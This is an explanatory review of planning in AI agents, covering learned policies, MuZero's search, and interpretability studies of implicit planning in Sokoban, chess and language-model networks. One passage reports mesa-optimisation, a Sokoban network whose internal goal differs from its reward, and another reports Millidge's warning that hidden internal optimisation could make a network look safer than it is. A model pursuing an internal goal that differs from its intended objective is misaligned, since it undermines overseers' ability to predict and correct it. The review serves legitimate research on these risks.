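Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, learn policies in the form of readable rules. One example, a policy for clearing a chosen block, uses only two features: whether the gripper is holding a block (H) and how many blocks are above the chosen one (m). If the gripper is empty and m is above zero, the robot picks up a block from above the chosen one, which reduces m. If the gripper is full, the robot puts the block down somewhere that leaves m unchanged. Because m can only fall, the policy must eventually stop. If the second rule allowed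 m to change, the robot could pick up the same block and put it back forever. A check on the rules alone can detect this difference, whatever H and m stand for. For someone overseeing an agent, this check has an advantage over testing because it rules out endless loops even on problems nobody has tried.

Earlier methods of this kind could handle only a few hundred states and features in training, while Bonet and Geffner's method handles millions of states and hundreds of thousands of features. It uses an ordinary planner to produce example solutions and then looks for rules that generalise them, so the planning now happens during training. To reach this scale, the method gives up the earlier guarantee of finding a policy whenever the available features allow one, although Bonet and Geffner say they can often see why it fails. Both symbolic methods and neural networks have also had trouble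 with features that require keeping track of more than two objects at once.

Neural networks scale to larger problems. In *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies*, Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026) test their policies on problems from a 2023 planning competition, including a blocks world with 488 blocks. They report that the policies significantly outperform both earlier learned policies and LAMA, a strong general-purpose planner.

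These policies search before every choice, so this result does not show that reflexes beat planning. A program explores sequences of actions from the current state and keeps a new state only if it contains a fact that has not yet come up in the search, which keeps the search small. The network then scores every state the search has reached, and the agent heads for one of them. In a delivery task with any number of packages, each package takes two such choices, one to pick it up and one to deliver it, regardless of the distance. The search finds the route, so the network has to learn only which subgoal to pursue.

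By the definition used for Shakey and MuZero, this is explicit planning at decision time with a hand-written model. Aichmüller and colleagues include it because it simplifies the problem the network has to learn and supplies distinctions the network cannot compute by itself. To make the search fast enough for thousands of objects, they gave up the guarantee that the original version offers for simple problems. Their results show that a learned policy can replace most of a planner's search, but that a small amount of search is still useful.

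### Learners and solvers

Unlike these policies, LAMA can start on a domain it has never encountered as soon as someone writes down the actions. A policy trained on blocks is of no use for deliveries. In *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018), Geffner made this the main difference between what he calls learners and solvers. Both compute a function f that turns an input x into an output. A learner works out f in advance from data or experience and then applies it quickly. A solver has no training and computes f(x) from a model each time it receives a new x. Planners are solvers, and so are programs that test whether a logical formula can be true.

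Geffner compares learners and solvers to the fast, intuitive "System 1" and the slow, analytical "System 2" of psychology. Learners are fast but opaque and tied to their experience. Solvers are transparent and general, but all the models he considers are intractable, so a complete solver may need exponential time in the worst case. In practice, solvers reduce the time needed by exploiting the structure of a problem. A common method is to assume that actions never undo anything, solve that easier problem, and use the length of the solution to estimate the distance to the real goal. A planner can compute this estimate in any domain, while a learner can acquire a similar estimate for a problem it has trained on, but not one that is valid for all problems.

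He thought networks would struggle with blocks worlds of arbitrary size because their inputs have a fixed size. Networks that process objects and relations have since largely overcome that limit, but his point about moving to an entirely new domain still applies to the general policies described above.

He also gives an example that falls between the two categories. Bonet and others used a planner to design a controller that would move a visual marker onto a green block in an unknown position, giving the planner only one arrangement of blocks. The resulting controller moves the marker along the table, up each tower it meets, and back down if the tower has no green block. It works for any number and arrangement of blocks. The planner had produced a general reflex, much like those Connell designed by hand for Herbert.

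### A theorem about general agents

An agent that can pursue many goals without a planner may still have learned how its environment works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, it must have. The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities must not change over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must see the whole state and always make the same choice in the same circumstances.

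The agent's goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or either-or combinations of these sequences. A subgoal might be to reach a certain state at the next step or eventually. A maintenance robot's goal, for example, might be to carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

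Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem states that anyone who knows the agent's policy can compute an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives some values of this bound.

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Number of subgoals n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
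| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.100 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.002 |

Longer goals require the agent to have more accurate information, even if it often fails. But in the last row, the possible error is twice the probability itself, so the agent could be competent by this standard and still have learned nothing about an event that happens once in a thousand times. This matters because rare accidents are often what people most want an agent to know about.

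The proof extracts the information from the agent's choices between either-or goals, without looking inside the agent. Suppose a door opens with an unknown probability each time a robot pushes it. Before pushing it 100 times, the robot must predict whether the door will open at most k times or more than k times, and it succeeds if the prediction is correct. A competent robot picks the likelier result, so it chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If it switches at about k = 30, the probability is about 0.3. Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on trained agents and report that it recovered accurate models even from agents that fell well short of the theorem's standard of competence.

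The theorem does not apply to every agent. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing useful about the probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is only good at goals it can achieve with its next action. Its choices show which action is best for an immediate result but not how likely that result is. The theorem also excludes agents with a single task, such as Herbert, because they do not respond to a range of goals. It does not cover agents in environments with irreversible changes, such as the panel of switches, or agents that can see only part of their surroundings, which include most robots. Brooks's claim that a robot can do without a world model may hold for his simpler robots but not for agents that can follow many long instructions.

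The theorem does not show that a general agent plans. The extraction method uses only the policy, meaning the agent's choices for each goal and history. It would recover the same model from an agent that searches and from a table of the same choices, like the chess table described earlier, even though the table makes no predictions. The policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but the agent might not represent that information in a usable form or consult it when it acts. To find out whether it does, researchers have to examine its internal activity.

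The result could still help people predict an agent's behavior. An extracted model would show where the agent's information about its surroundings is accurate and where it may be wrong. It would not show which goal the agent will pursue, because the person extracting the model chooses the goals.

### Does generality require planning?

People discussing AI safety online sometimes make an informal version of Ginsberg's argument. They say that any generally capable agent must plan, because without planning it would need a separate learned response for every case, such as one for each person it met, and this would waste too much memory and training data.

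The blocks world is a counterexample to the first step, because two rules cover more arrangements than any robot could see. A policy can also apply what it has learned from some cases to others. A network that has learned how people tend to react to an offer can take a description of a new person as part of its input, so it needs no separate entry for her. Such a network has some general knowledge of people, as the argument requires, but it could go straight from that knowledge to an action. The theorem on world models likewise gives a reason to expect that general agents have information about the consequences of their actions, but not that all of them compare possible futures.

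The argument works better for tasks like the panel of switches, where a compact model exists and a compact, fast policy probably doesn't. An agent that meets many such tasks will do better if it stores the model and works out its responses when it needs them. The complexity results concern the worst case, so they can't establish how many real tasks are like this. Writing a large program or running a long negotiation may well involve choices that interact as the switches do, but nobody has proved this, and people usually accept solutions that are far from optimal.

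Planning also has a benefit that does not depend on memory. Ginsberg suggests defining cognitive behaviour as behaviour that an agent can improve with more mental effort. A planner can spend a second on an easy choice and an hour on a hard one, whereas a fixed policy gives the same answer in a given situation however much time is available.

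## What search at decision time adds in games and control tasks

Many game-playing programs combine a trained network with a search procedure, so researchers can measure what search adds at decision time by switching it off and seeing how much worse the program plays. Search can also produce the examples that the network learns from, and in many tasks this matters more than its use during play.

### How MuZero chooses a move

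Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build MuZero's learned model of a board game or an Atari video game from three functions that they train together:

- The representation function turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers: s = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state: (r, s′) = g(s, a).
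- The prediction function takes a hidden state and gives a probability for each action, together with a value, which is an estimate of the reward still to come: (p, v) = f(s).

The hidden states only have to contain what the program needs to predict rewards, values and good moves, so they don't have to describe the board or the screen.

Before each move in a board game, MuZero runs 800 simulations. In Atari games it runs 50. A simulation works like this:

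1. Start from the current hidden state and follow the tree of moves examined so far, taking the action with the highest score at each point.
2. On reaching an action that no simulation has tried there, use g to predict its reward and the next hidden state, use f to get probabilities and a value for that state, and add the state to the tree.
3. Pass the new estimate back along the path, updating the average value and the number of visits for every action on it.

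The score in the first step is

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that went through action a, on a scale from 0 to 1. P(a) is the probability that the network gave the action before any search. N(a) counts the visits to that action, N counts the visits to all of them, and c is about 1.25. Suppose that 100 simulations have produced these invented figures for a position with three moves:

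| Move | Network's first guess P | Average value Q | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.62 | 70 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 25 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.45 | 5 | 0.66 |

The next simulation tries B. Its average value is the lowest of the three, but the network gave it a high initial probability and the search has visited it much less often than A. The second part of a move's score shrinks as its visits accumulate, so a low average eventually outweighs the network's initial probability. When the search ends, MuZero picks its real move at random in proportion to the visits. If the search stopped here, MuZero would play A 70% of the time, although the network alone gave B the highest probability.

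### How search becomes a policy

MuZero stores each position with the visit proportions, the search's estimate of its value and the rewards that followed. Training adjusts the three functions to fit these records. In the example, it shifts the network's probabilities for the three moves from 30, 60 and 10 per cent towards 70, 25 and 5. The value estimate moves towards the final result in board games, and in Atari games towards the rewards of the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the value after them. Training also fits the functions' predictions of these quantities for the five moves after the stored position, which is how the model learns to look ahead.

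The improved network guides the next round of searches, which produce better targets because they start from better guesses. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that knew the rules of Go, learned the same way. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues call tree search used this way a "policy improvement operator" in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). After many rounds, the network's first guess contains much of what once took hundreds of simulations to find. So MuZero's search is decision-time planning when it picks a move, and background planning when its results train a policy that can later act without search.

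Beren Millidge, in a post called *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, gives two terms for this arrangement that resemble Geffner's solvers and learners. Direct optimisation takes the problem at hand, x, and looks for the answer y that minimises some loss L(x, y), as a tree search does for a single position. Amortised optimisation uses many problems that already have solutions, and chooses the parameters θ of a function to minimise

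L(f_θ(x₁), y₁) + L(f_θ(x₂), y₂) + …

and then answers a new problem x with f_θ(x), its trained guess. Collecting the solutions and training on them is expensive, but the cost is spread over many cheap answers, which is what "amortised" means. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best answer, while an amortised one would find only the best guess that its data support.

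Millidge pays more attention than Geffner to systems that contain both planning and learned responses. He thinks advanced AI will most likely be a hybrid that relies mainly on amortised guesses, because they take so little compute, though he says he is highly uncertain. He also points out that the main difficulty with amortised optimisation is getting solutions to learn from. MuZero gets them from its own search, so a network that plays well without search may do so because of planning during training.

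In Atari games, search at decision time adds little to the trained network. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played well even with a single simulation per move, which amounts to acting on the network's initial output. More simulations improved its scores slightly, up to about 100 per move. In Go, its play kept improving as they extended the search to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. They suggest the difference arises because the learned model is less accurate in Atari games.

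### Switching off the search

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a DeepMind study by Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), tested MuZero's uses of search separately on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small maze game called Minipacman, Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three simulated control tasks (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). The team trained five versions of the program ten times on each task. They scaled the results so that 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full MuZero.

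| Search for learning targets | Search for gathering data | Search at test time | Median strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step only | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step only | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Search for gathering data means using search to choose the agent's actions during training. The agent then plays better and reaches situations that a weaker player would rarely see, so it learns from more useful experience. Each of the two uses of search in training adds almost the same amount on its own, and together they recover about nine tenths of the full program's strength. The version in the top row still looks one step ahead in the model when it computes its targets, so its score of 46.7% reflects some planning.

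Search at test time adds about ten points. In another comparison, which left out Go, Hamrick and colleagues found a gain of 7.4 points. Gains varied widely around the median, and only Acrobot and 9×9 Go benefited strongly. Sokoban did not, which is surprising because people usually regard it as a planning puzzle. In Sokoban, search mattered mainly for producing the learning targets. Some networks may also plan internally when playing Sokoban, as a later section discusses.

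The search that trains a good policy can be shallow. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two steps, the trained policies still performed reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. The agents had to account for distant consequences, and they did so through the value estimate at the end of the search, which predicts how well the rest of the episode will go. Much of the foresight therefore came from the trained network, and the search only had to compare a few continuations.

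These 2020 experiments tested one algorithm. Hamrick and colleagues note that each agent had a single task, in settings that were mostly predictable and fully visible. They also suspect that popular test environments require less reasoning than researchers assume. The 2026 policies by Aichmüller and colleagues had to solve planning problems of many sizes, and they benefited from a short search before each choice. We therefore can't infer from Hamrick's figures how much search would help an agent that constantly meets new problems.

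### When more search makes play worse

Several of Hamrick's agents did worse when given more time to plan, which should not normally happen. With 625 simulations per move at test time, far more than in training, the median score was 4.7 points below the standard program's. One likely reason is that small errors in the learned model add up over long imagined sequences. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator removed this source of error, but typically raised scores by only about two points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, though part of that gain was unfair because the simulator gave the agent information a player could not see, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

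Any amount of breadth-first search made performance collapse, even with the real simulator. This search examines every action at one depth before going deeper, whereas MuZero's usual search concentrates on actions to which its network assigns high probability. Sokoban has five possible actions, so five steps of breadth-first search try each action once. Choosing the one with the highest estimated value gave much worse results than taking the action the network proposed before any search.

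Since the simulator was exact, the errors must have come from the value estimates. An agent has plenty of experience with the actions it often takes and very little with the rest. Suppose it estimates the value of its three usual moves to within 0.02, but its estimates for two neglected moves can be wrong by 0.5. If one of the neglected moves is bad but its estimate is high enough to look best, a search that considers all five equally will choose it. Considering more moves can therefore make the agent more likely to pick one it has overestimated. The network's policy reduces this risk by keeping the search among familiar moves.

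The same weakness limits search in unfamiliar settings. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, then performance dropped sharply. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but their scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the new mazes.

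This complicates the common argument that agents need planning to generalise. If an agent's policy and value estimates are poor in a new situation, they give search little guidance. Hamrick and colleagues say that if the estimates are good, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model at all. Their point applies to search that depends on learned estimates, not to symbolic planners such as LAMA, which compute their estimates from a description of the new problem.

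Alver and Precup reached a more favourable conclusion about planning during play. They compared modern decision-time and background planners in small illustrative experiments, some of which transferred an agent to a different task. The decision-time planners did as well or better. They argue that this is partly because these agents can still improve on their stored policy at test time. They compared two ways of planning, so their result does not contradict Hamrick's finding that most of MuZero's strength comes from search during training.

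### Go, chess and Hex

In two-player games, an opponent can exploit a single bad move, and programs rely more on search. Researchers measure playing strength with Elo ratings, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 75% of the points.

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search by always playing the move to which it gave the highest probability. Its Elo rating was 3,055, against 5,185 for the full program with five seconds of search per move. If the Elo formula held over such a large gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. It still played almost as well as AlphaGo Fan (rated 3,144), a 2015 program that used search and had beaten the European champion. Search also produced the network's training data. The program learned from games against itself, and in the run whose search settings Silver and colleagues describe,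 it ran 1,600 simulations before each move.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to compress a chess engine's search into a single network. They used Stockfish 16, a leading engine that relies on search, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from ten million human games. At 50 milliseconds per move, one copy of Stockfish working through the moves one at a time would need 8,864 days to make all 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, to predict these estimates. Their largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorisation cannot explain this, because almost every game soon reaches positions not in the training data.

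The same network's rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the two groups' ratings are not comparable and that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had trouble finishing games it had already won. Its training data gave every forced win the same value, 100%, so it did not learn to distinguish a win in three moves from a win in five. It also had no record of its previous moves, so it might switch between winning plans without completing any of them. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose among the network's top five moves whenever the network rated them all above 99%, so the program that played people on Lichess had some help from search.

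Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that plays several games, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. A policy network rates moves directly, while a program that uses a value network, which rates positions, must evaluate the position after each legal move, which is one step of look-ahead.

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | With 400 simulations |
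|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added 478 points to AlphaZero's better network-only rating and 440 to Leela's. The transformer also fell about 400 points short of the version of Stockfish that had produced its training data, scoring 2299 against 2711. It solved 95.4% of chess puzzles, almost matching the 95.6% solved by AlphaZero with search, but AlphaZero was clearly stronger over whole games. Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading too much into such comparisons, because the programs differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they see.

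Better network design can narrow the gap. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, describes transformers built for playing strength. According to Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's transformers outperform theirs at a similar size while using less computation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) continues the work on chess without search using a transformer that can produce a move for any position. It updates Ruoss's method with training data from Stockfish 17, so it still depends on a planner for its examples.

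Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far extra training can replace search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, which uses search to generate the training data, and tested a selection on a 9×9 board with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. For a given playing strength, ten times more computation in training reduced the computation needed at test time by a factor of about fifteen, down to a tree with a single node. At this rate, an agent with a hundred times more training could play as well with one node as it did with 225 before the extra training.

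Whether the exchange saves compute depends on how many moves the agent has to make. If training the original agent takes T compute and searching for one move takes m, the agent uses T + nm over n moves. An agent with ten times the training uses 10T + nm/15, which is less once n is greater than about 9.6 × T/m. If training takes as much compute as searching for a million moves, the heavily trained agent uses less in total after about 9.6 million moves. According to Jones, training does not have a larger advantage because search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for all the positions that might arise.

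The exchange rate comes from a small game in which the best agents already played almost perfectly, so it may not apply to harder problems. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found a similar relation between training computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago. That supports Jones's account of training but doesn't test the exchange rate.

### Is explicit planning overvalued?

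Planning at decision time looks overvalued for single, familiar tasks. It helped little in six of Hamrick's eight tasks, and an engineer who needs fast responses in such tasks could reasonably leave it out. But most of the same results also show how much planning contributes to training. Search produced the training data for AlphaGo Zero, MuZero and the Hex networks, and the training labels for the chess transformer, so none of these systems shows that a strong policy can develop without planning.

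Agents that never used a planner provide better evidence that high Atari scores do not require planning. R2D2, which learned the games directly from experience, had a median score of about 1,921% of a human tester's, compared with 2,041% for MuZero, which beat it in 42 of 57 games. Planning helped more when experience was scarce. With 200 million frames per game, a version of MuZero that reran its search on positions from old games scored 731%, and the best of the agents without planning scored 431%. Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote in 2019 that agents learning without a model were still far behind in Go and chess.

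The claim is weakest for games against strong opponents, where search during play added hundreds or even thousands of rating points. These experiments did not test it for agents that move between unrelated tasks. A later section covers step-by-step reasoning in language models, which is a different form of extra computation.

These programs also lack some of the advantages that explicit planning gave people in controlling Shakey, whose plans they could read. A person can read the moves in MuZero's search tree but not the predicted situations they lead to, because the hidden states have no fixed meaning. Giving MuZero a new goal is also hard, because its model predicts the reward it was trained on and its hidden states may omit anything irrelevant to that reward. An engineer could give AlphaGo Zero a new rule for scoring finished games, but its network would still guide the search by the old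 rule.

Millidge argues that direct and amortised optimisers also differ in how predictable they are. An amortised agent tends to act much as it did in training, and the main danger is that it will guess badly in an unfamiliar case. A direct optimiser with enough extra computation can behave in ways that were not apparent from its earlier choices. He adds that a network might learn to do direct optimisation internally, and people could then overestimate its safety.

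People need to test a system like MuZero with different amounts of search, because an agent that passes its tests with 50 simulations per move may choose differently with 5,000. When MuZero searched for much longer than it had in training, its average scores in Atari games changed little, but its play in Go kept getting stronger, so tests with short searches would have underestimated how well it could play Go.

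## Planning found inside networks that were given no planner

MuZero's search procedure is written in its code, but the code of an ordinary neural network lists only arithmetic operations, and what they compute depends on numbers set during training. Researchers therefore look for implicit planning in a network's behaviour and in its activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input. Their most detailed evidence comes from the puzzle game Sokoban.

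### Why training might produce a planner

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. There are far too many possible levels for a network to memorise the solutions. Training by reward strengthens any internal computation that helps to solve levels, including checking where a push would lead. A network could therefore learn to plan without anyone programming it to, if it can do enough steps of calculation before each move.

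In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether a network could learn to plan without a built-in planner. Their network, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has several layers with memory and runs them repeatedly before each move. The standard version runs three layers three times and carries its memory over to the next move. Each layer's activations form a grid that matches the board. The network has no search tree or programmed model of the game, and it learned from reward alone.

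Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to cope with new situations, learn from limited data and do better with more time to compute. After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of new levels. An ordinary deep network solved 96%, and the best of three networks designed to imitate planning solved 84%. When the researchers made the DRC stand still for up to ten steps before it began, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The same delay did not help a simpler network with memory.

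As with skilled play, however, learned rules of thumb might also explain this behaviour.

### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues examined the internals of a standard-size DRC network to see whether it met their three conditions: it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

They tested the first condition with linear probes. A probe is a small program that tries to read one specific fact from a network's activations. At each square of the board, a layer of this network holds a list of 32 numbers, g. For each possible answer k, the probe has 32 weights of its own, wₖ, and computes a score by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results:

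score(k) = wₖ · g

One set of probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off a square, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square. Each probe scored five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never), and its prediction was the one with the highest score. The probes were trained on 3,000 games and tested on 1,000 others.

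A probe with so few weights can hardly solve a Sokoban level itself. Probes that received the raw board instead of the activations did much worse, so the network must have computed most of the information about its future moves.

When Bush and colleagues drew the readings as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although some had gaps. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one or assigned a box to a different target. The evidence for the second condition consists of these examples rather than a measured rate.

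The plans also improved when the agent had more time to think. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers, and the readings predicted its later moves better as the runs went on. Among copies of the network saved during training, those with clearer plans benefited more from extra thinking time. Taufeeque and others had earlier found, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), that this benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps and then kept growing on hard levels.

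### Changing the plan

A probe can read information that the network never uses. To test whether the plans affected the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues edited them. They took the probe's weights for an answer and added them to the activations at one square:

g′ = g + wₖ

This raises the probe's score for answer k. If the network uses the same information, it should act as though k were true.

The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. Their edits marked the squares on the short route as "never" and pointed the agent, or a box, towards the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, the researchers made the same edits with random weights of similar size.

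| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's path, probe weights | Box's path, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure averages results from five sets of weights, tried on 200 levels. Random disturbances had widely varying effects on the agent's path, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points, so some were apparently enough to put the agent off the short route. The probe weights still did much better. The evidence is weakest for box paths in the first layer, where the difference is about 25 points. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the edit also changed the rest of the plan to fit the new route, as expected if the network were planning around it.

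### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in another DRC network, whose plans can be read without probes. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. In a channel for "right", a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. Across the three layers, 59 of the 96 channels hold parts of routes. Erasing the memory in those channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

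The network builds a route in four steps:

1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent activate the first squares of possible routes beside them.
2. Other filters extend each route by a square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. They extend straight lines more strongly than turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The extension filters spread these back along the route and erase it, which lets another route emerge.
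4. If two routes would send a box in different directions from the same square, the channel with the higher number suppresses the other.

Suppose a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appear at first with nearly equal strength, but after a step or two the slightly stronger one eliminates the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

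The mechanism resembles the spreading excitation that Mataric designed for Toto's map, but the network learned it through training. The extension filters also contain part of a world model, since they encode where a box ends up after a push in each direction.

Taufeeque and colleagues connect their results to a concern that Evan Hubinger and others raised in 2019 in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training optimises a network by adjusting it to get more reward. If the trained network pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning, it is a mesa-optimiser. The concern is that its goal may differ from the reward its designers chose, even if the two led to the same behaviour during training.

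According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimiser whose internal goal differs slightly from its reward. The reward falls with every step the agent takes, but the numbers in the path channels do not record a route's length. Short routes usually win only because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The mismatch is harmless in a puzzle. Whether the network counts as a mesa-optimiser depends on interpreting the path numbers as estimates of value, which is reasonable because they determine which route survives.

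### Look-ahead in a chess network

The Sokoban network was built for research, and its grid of activations suits a game about routes. Leela Chess Zero is a working chess engine. Its policy network learned from the moves that search preferred, so it could have learned either to reproduce the results of search or to look ahead on its own.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested the policy network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should need information about h4 before it plays the knight move.

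"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. The paper runs the network on a chess puzzle and on a slightly altered position in which the solution works less well, then copies the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original one. In the middle layers, the effect was unusually large when the square was the one on which the third move would land. On average, it was enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%.

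A probe could also predict the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play chess without search has a similar design, so Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may look ahead internally too.

Their study followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives, so it did not show planning in the full sense. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the same network considers several lines and processes information about the board up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly with the position.

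Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's final output stage to its earlier layers to see which move each layer favoured. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. Most of these solutions involved giving up a piece, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Signs of look-ahead remained, and probes could often read the later moves of the solution.

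Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for cautious play, because the last layers gave more weight to factors such as the safety of the player's own king. When they altered the activations to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong in this way, but failed some it had previously solved. They don't know exactly how the network implements the preference, but it acts as an override that nobody designed, replacing the move that look-ahead found. Researchers who find a plan inside a network therefore still need to check whether the network follows it.

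### Planned words in language models

A language model produces one token at a time, but it may have to prepare for a later word. In a comment on the forum post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the Anthropic researchers who did the work described there gives the example of naming someone who studies the stars. The model needs to have settled on "astronomer" to choose "an" instead of "a". Training a model only to predict the next word therefore rewards some looking ahead.

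*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, can prepare for a word well before writing it. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model's second line ended in "rabbit". To find out why, they approximated its activations with features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

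Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the probability of the final word, but only when done at the line break. Features for planned words appeared in about half of the poems examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the method may have missed it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for this kind of planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word (forward planning) and that also shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning). Predicting a later word from the model's activations is not enough, because a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass that test without planning.

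Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The smallest models always continued with "a", while the largest usually chose "an" when the answer required it. Suppressing the features for "accountant" and similar answers made the successful models worse at the "an" sentences, and strengthening those features made the failing models much better.

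In couplets, the Qwen models often identified a rhyme early, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that the rhyme shaped the rest of the line. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and finds that changing the activations alters both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The two results may be compatible, since a model could have the ability to write towards a word that researchers impose but seldom do so unprompted. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also uses an intervention as its stricter test. A position in the text counts as a causally active planning site only if replacing its activations with those from a run with another rhyme substantially redirects the output to that rhyme.

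These definitions are weaker than the one Bush and colleagues use. They require a goal and steps that lead to it, but the model need not predict and compare the consequences of different courses of action. "Rabbit" and "habit" are competing options, but the experiments do not show that the model imagined a line for each and chose the better one.

### Planning or rules of thumb?

A sceptic could accept all these findings and still deny that the networks plan. Each filter in the Sokoban network follows a simple local rule, such as extending a route to the next square. On this view, training has produced a collection of heuristics whose combined result looks like planning in one kind of puzzle.

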